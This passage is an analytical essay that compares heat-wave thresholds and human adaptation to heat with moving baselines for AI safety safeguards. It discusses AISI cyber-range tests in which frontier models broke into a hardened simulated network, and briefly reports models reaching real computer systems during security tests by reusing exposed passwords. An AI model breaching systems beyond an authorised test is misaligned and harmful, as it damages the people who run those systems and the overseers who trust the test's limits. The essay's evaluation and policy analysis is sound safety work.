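Australia's heat index allows for some adaptation. Nairn and Fawcett (2014), in *The Excess Heat Factor*, multiply two numbers. The first is how far the average temperature of a three-day period exceeds the 95th percentile of daily mean temperatures at that place in 1971–2000. The percentile covers all days of the year, so about 18 days a year exceed it. The second number is how far the same three days exceed the average of the previous thirty days, and it counts as at least 1. With *T*₃ for the three-day mean, *T*₉₅ for the percentile and *T*₃₀ for the previous month's mean, the index is

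EHF = (*T*₃ − *T*₉₅) × max(1, *T*₃ − *T*₃₀)

A heat wave is present when the result is positive. In these invented cases the percentile is 27 °C.

| Three-day mean | Previous month's mean | Above the percentile | Above the previous month | Excess Heat Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 24 °C | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 30 °C | 28 °C | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 30 °C | 29.5 °C | 3 | 0.5, counts as 1 | 3 |
| 26 °C | 18 °C | −1 | 8 | −8 (no heat wave) |

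The same three days score three times as high after a cool month as after a warm one, because people have had less time to acclimatise. But three hot days still count as a heat wave after a hot month, since the second number never falls below 1. A sudden jump in temperature counts as one only if the three days are also hot by the standards of 1971–2000.

The thirty-day window has a physical basis, unlike the thirty-year climate normal. The human body takes two to six weeks to adapt to higher temperatures, so the moving baseline covers roughly the period in which vulnerability changes. Queensland's health department has used the index since 2015 to trigger messages and responses during heat waves, according to *Ambulance Attendance in the State of Queensland, Australia*.

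However, the index does not account for adaptation over decades. If the climate warms by 2 °C, the spell in the first row becomes one of 32 °C after a month at 26 °C, and its score rises from 18 to 30. That increase is right only if people cope with heat no better than they did in the late twentieth century.

### How far have people adapted to a warmer climate?

Researchers often study long-term adaptation through the minimum mortality temperature, the daily mean temperature at which the fewest people die. *Long Term Adaptation to Heat Stress* (Folkerts, Bröde and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison in which this temperature was 21 °C in Boston and 27 °C in Miami, so people seem to adapt to the climate they live in. If they also adapt as that climate warms, the minimum mortality temperature should rise.

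| Place and period | Warming | Rise in the minimum mortality temperature |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1968–2009, people over 65 | 1.6 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Netherlands, 1995–2017, people aged 65 and over | 0.03 °C a year | 0.11 or 0.15 °C a year by two methods, none by a third |
| Stockholm, 1901–2009, all ages | 1.4 °C | about 0.8 °C per decade |

The French figures come from *Space–Time Covariation of Mortality with Temperature* (Todd and Valleron, 2015), which divided the country into 30-kilometre squares and analysed nearly 16.5 million deaths. People adapted to about half of the warming, so a heat threshold that rose as much as French summers did would have ended up 0.8 °C too high, provided that the rest of the mortality curve moved with its lowest point. Regions of France that differed by 1.6 °C differed by 1.1 °C in the temperature at which mortality was lowest. People who had always lived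 somewhere warm had apparently adapted further than people whose region had warmed within a few decades.

In the other two places, the minimum mortality temperature rose several times as fast as the climate warmed, so warming can't be the main reason. In *Evolution of Minimum Mortality Temperature in Stockholm, Sweden, 1901–2009*, Oudin Åström, Tornevi and colleagues (2015) point to the large social changes of the period. Life expectancy for Swedish men rose from about 53 to 79, and housing and medicine improved. Folkerts and colleagues mention better buildings, more air conditioning and a national heat warning system that began in 2007. They also note that vulnerability to heat was already falling a century ago, before there was much warming to adapt to. Much of the protection was a by-product of people becoming richer and healthier, so there is no particular reason to expect it to keep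 pace with further warming.

The temperature with the fewest deaths is also less certain than a thermometer reading. For the same Dutch deaths, the three statistical methods gave minimums of 15.3, 16.4 and 18.9 °C, a wider spread than the whole French shift. The minimum can move for reasons unrelated to heat. If better heating prevents deaths on cool days, the minimum shifts towards cooler temperatures, even though people cope with hot days exactly as before.

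It also does not rise everywhere. In Toledo, in central Spain, it fell between 1975 and 2003, which researchers there attributed to an ageing population. *Temporal change in minimum mortality temperature under changing climate* describes the earlier findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting a rise and others no change or a fall.

Most studies of deaths in hot weather find that people have become less vulnerable to heat. In Zürich, this prevented about 730 deaths in 2004–2018, or 29% of the heat deaths that would otherwise have occurred, according to *Refining methods for attributing health impacts to climate change*. Heat deaths due to climate change still rose, because the extra heat outweighed the drop in vulnerability. In Germany, the added risk of death on very hot days fell after the mid-1990s, but *Improvements in life expectancy mask rising trends in heat-related excess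 mortality* estimates that it would have risen if life expectancy had stayed the same.

How much of this will continue is disputed. *Outpacing climate change* criticises projections that assume no further adaptation, since European studies keep finding that vulnerability has declined. That seems a fair criticism of the projections, but *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change*, which covers 854 European cities, shows how much adaptation might be needed. Even after subtracting the deaths that milder winters would prevent, cutting the risk from heat by 10% made little difference. A 50% cut offset the effect of warming in the two lower-emission scenarios but not in the highest one, where only a 90% cut clearly did.

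### The limits of heat tolerance

People can adapt to heat only up to a limit, usually expressed as a wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. This is roughly the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce, so it shows how well sweat can cool the body. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, reached in 35 °C air at 100% humidity or in hotter, drier air, a person can no longer lose heat and will eventually die.

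*Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* points out that this theoretical limit, a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, already assumes a healthy adult who is resting, unclothed and fully acclimatised, so further acclimatisation can't raise it. Real limits are lower. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* reports that in some climate chamber tests, volunteers' body temperatures began to rise steadily at wet-bulb temperatures of about 30 to 31 °C. Researchers stop such tests long before anyone is in danger, so they have to model the lethal limits. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* estimates that an older adult in the shade at 10% humidity would not survive six hours above 46.4 °C. The wet-bulb temperature at that point is only 21.9 °C, so the 35 °C limit is dangerous to rely on in dry heat.

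Air conditioning lets people live in places that would otherwise be too hot, but it doesn't change how much heat their bodies can tolerate, so they are at risk when the power fails. A warning threshold can reasonably rise as people adapt, but it needs a ceiling below the point where adaptation stops working. India's rule has such a ceiling at 45 °C, although the right figure also depends on humidity and age.

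### Adaptation or habituation?

People can get used to a hazard without becoming any safer. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found a way to distinguish getting used to a hazard from becoming safer. From 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, they counted those about the weather in each county and week. They compared these counts with how far temperatures departed from the 1981–1990 average, both in that week and in the same week of the previous fifteen years.

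People tweeted more about unusual weather, but the effect wore off. After about five years of unusual cold at the same time of year, the cold no longer prompted extra tweets. This pattern implies that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years. Moore and colleagues project that, against this moving baseline, about a quarter of years this century would seem cooler than normal in the United States, even with high emissions and rapid warming.

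If people had adapted, the weather should also have bothered them less. Moore and colleagues tested this by measuring the mood of tweets that contained no weather words. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the weather, so their discomfort had not faded as their expectations changed.

The finding for heat is weaker than the one for cold because it comes from a smaller set of hot and humid weeks and has larger errors. Worse mood on Twitter is also a mild harm. The mortality studies show that people can become less likely to die of heat over several decades, which is compatible with the Twitter result. But anyone who used the volume of comment to measure vulnerability would have wrongly concluded that Americans adapt to extreme weather within about five years.

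The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If forty models can write a working cyberattack, the forty-first won't make the news, and a safety team may stop treating the ability as remarkable. Finding out whether the ability has become less harmful requires measuring the harm separately from the attention it gets, as Moore and colleagues did.

### Are defences keeping up with AI?

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence, since attacks are common enough to count and defenders can repair the flaws that attackers use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much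 harder range.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range follows many of the practices experts recommend to real companies, and nobody planted a way in. A model starts with access to the network but no password, and must gain control of the research department's computers. Constantin (2026) reports the outcome in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

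| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

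Zero Energy roughly resembles a company that has followed good advice to adapt to the threat of early 2026. Its defences held against Sol but failed against both versions of Astra. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons not to read this result as a forecast for real networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection on each computer but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended.

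The absence of security staff matters most, because a watchful team would have plenty of time to notice an intruder who spends fifteen hours in a network. So the test shows that good technical defenses alone no longer stop the best models, but it doesn't measure how well a company with both good defenses and a security team would do.

In March, three prominent security experts told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. By November, defenders were fixing flaws much faster. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people to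 find and fix flaws faster than ever. But the number of repairs isn't enough to tell how many flaws remain. If AI finds 1,500 in a month and developers fix 1,000, the backlog grows by 500, even if 1,000 is a record.

In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in repairs. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers can combine freely available hacking software with cheap, capable open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The statement gave no figure, and some of these attacks may have replaced ones that people would have carried out by hand.

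The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. This supports the experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), who think established security measures can largely control the threat. They are probably right about the attackers of autumn 2026, most of whom are using cheap models against organisations that neglect basic security. Zero Energy is a warning about later attackers, because cheaper models tend to gain the abilities of today's best ones. Johnson already described that spread in August, in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026).

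A company can also become more vulnerable without changing what it does. Suppose it installs software updates every 90 days, and attackers need 30 days to work out from a published fix how to attack systems that haven't installed it. If fixes come out at random times, each flaw leaves the company open to attack for 20 days on average. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the average rises to 44 days. In the terms of the test, *a* has become negative, and a safeguard that was strict enough before is now too loose. Weekly updates would bring the average below three days. Starks (2026), in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, reports that the FBI likewise wants organisations to replace quarterly updates with continuous ones.

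Biological defences are harder to judge, because catastrophic attacks are too rare for their number to show whether the defences work. One important defence is for companies that make DNA to order to screen each request for known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. If every supplier did this well, a chatbot's instructions for making a pathogen would be less useful to a novice, and a higher capability threshold might be justified. But a buyer refused by one supplier can try another, so screening by 95% of suppliers prevents far less than 95% of dangerous orders. A regulator who wants to relax a safeguard because of screening would need to test the whole market, for example by placing disguised orders with every supplier.

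### Does a delay give society time to adapt?

The best argument for letting safeguards lapse as models fall behind the frontier is that society has time to adapt before a new ability spreads. The ability usually appears first in a few expensive models whose developers control access. Open-weight models with the same ability follow some months later. Meanwhile, software companies can use the new models to find and repair flaws, and governments can prepare. By the time anyone can download a model with the ability, it should do less harm. A moving baseline would then follow society's vulnerability, with a lag.

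This argument has some merit. The record number of repairs in 2026 is what we would expect if it were right, and strict safeguards can hinder such repairs unless a company exempts vetted defenders.

The argument works only if the delay is at least as long as the time people need to adapt, and that time varies widely. A web browser that updates itself can be safe within days of a fix, while a factory may run the same control system for twenty years. The first Covid-19 vaccines took almost eleven months to get from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval in Britain, an extraordinarily fast pace, and most people then waited months longer for a dose. If an open-weight model of equal ability arrives after eight months, the browser will be ready, but the factory's control system and the vaccine will not. A single moving baseline for all abilities would therefore move too slowly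 for some hazards and much too fast for others.

Defenders have to prepare for the next model as well as the last one. As a small example, AISI spent five months building a network to challenge the best models, and the models broke into it the first time AISI tested them.

The delay isn't guaranteed either, because someone could steal a model's parameters or a developer could release an open-weight model that matches the frontier. Accidents can also end the delay at once. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, and the people who ran those systems had no head start.

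Even a long delay helps only if defenders use it. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a hospital server loses very little, while a security team whose agent does the same may have shut down an intensive care unit. Defenders therefore have to check more of what their agents do, which takes time.

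A delay gives people a chance to adapt, but a rule that drops safeguards after a set number of months assumes that they have adapted. The availability of similar models also does not show that anyone has become less vulnerable to harm.

### Where the comparison with heat fails

AI developers plan around safety thresholds, whereas the weather doesn't respond to heat wave definitions. Surrey's afternoons stayed just as hot when the Met Office raised the county's threshold to 28 °C. A company can avoid a safeguard that starts at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run by using 9%. If the baseline is the best open-weight model, a company can raise it by releasing a better one. Developers also often choose the tests that measure their models. However, a fixed threshold can encourage safety work, since a company that expects to reach it next year has a reason to build the safeguards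 now. The meteorology of heat waves doesn't help predict which response a rule will get.

Heat and AI also differ in whether the hazard or the defences change faster. The human body acclimatises within weeks, while the Dutch climate warmed by 0.03 °C a year, so the speed of physical acclimatisation never limited how well people adapted. With AI, the hazard changes faster than most of the defences. At METR's current estimate of the growth rate, a company that reviews its security once a year faces models whose time horizon has grown about tenfold since the last review.

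Attackers also choose their targets. If 90% of the homes in a city have air conditioning that fully protects the people inside, a heat wave will kill roughly 90% fewer people than it would if no homes had it. If 90% of companies have fixed a flaw, an attacker with an AI agent can search for the other 10%, and the number of successful attacks may hardly fall. Average vulnerability is therefore a good enough measure for heat, but it can make society look much safer from AI misuse than it is.

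Researchers could estimate how far French people had adapted only because they had millions of deaths to analyse. No comparable data exist for engineered pandemics or for AI systems that escape human control, so *a* is unknown for these hazards, and a regulator who raises a threshold is guessing. Oceanographers advised a fixed baseline for species whose speed of adaptation nobody knows, and their reasoning seems to apply here too.

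AI can help people adapt to the risks it creates, whereas hotter summers don't help anyone build air conditioners. A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software. If finding the flaw takes most of the effort and a repair can reach every user overnight, people could adapt to AI faster than they have ever adapted to heat. But when the repair means replacing equipment in thousands of factories, a better model mostly identifies more equipment to replace.
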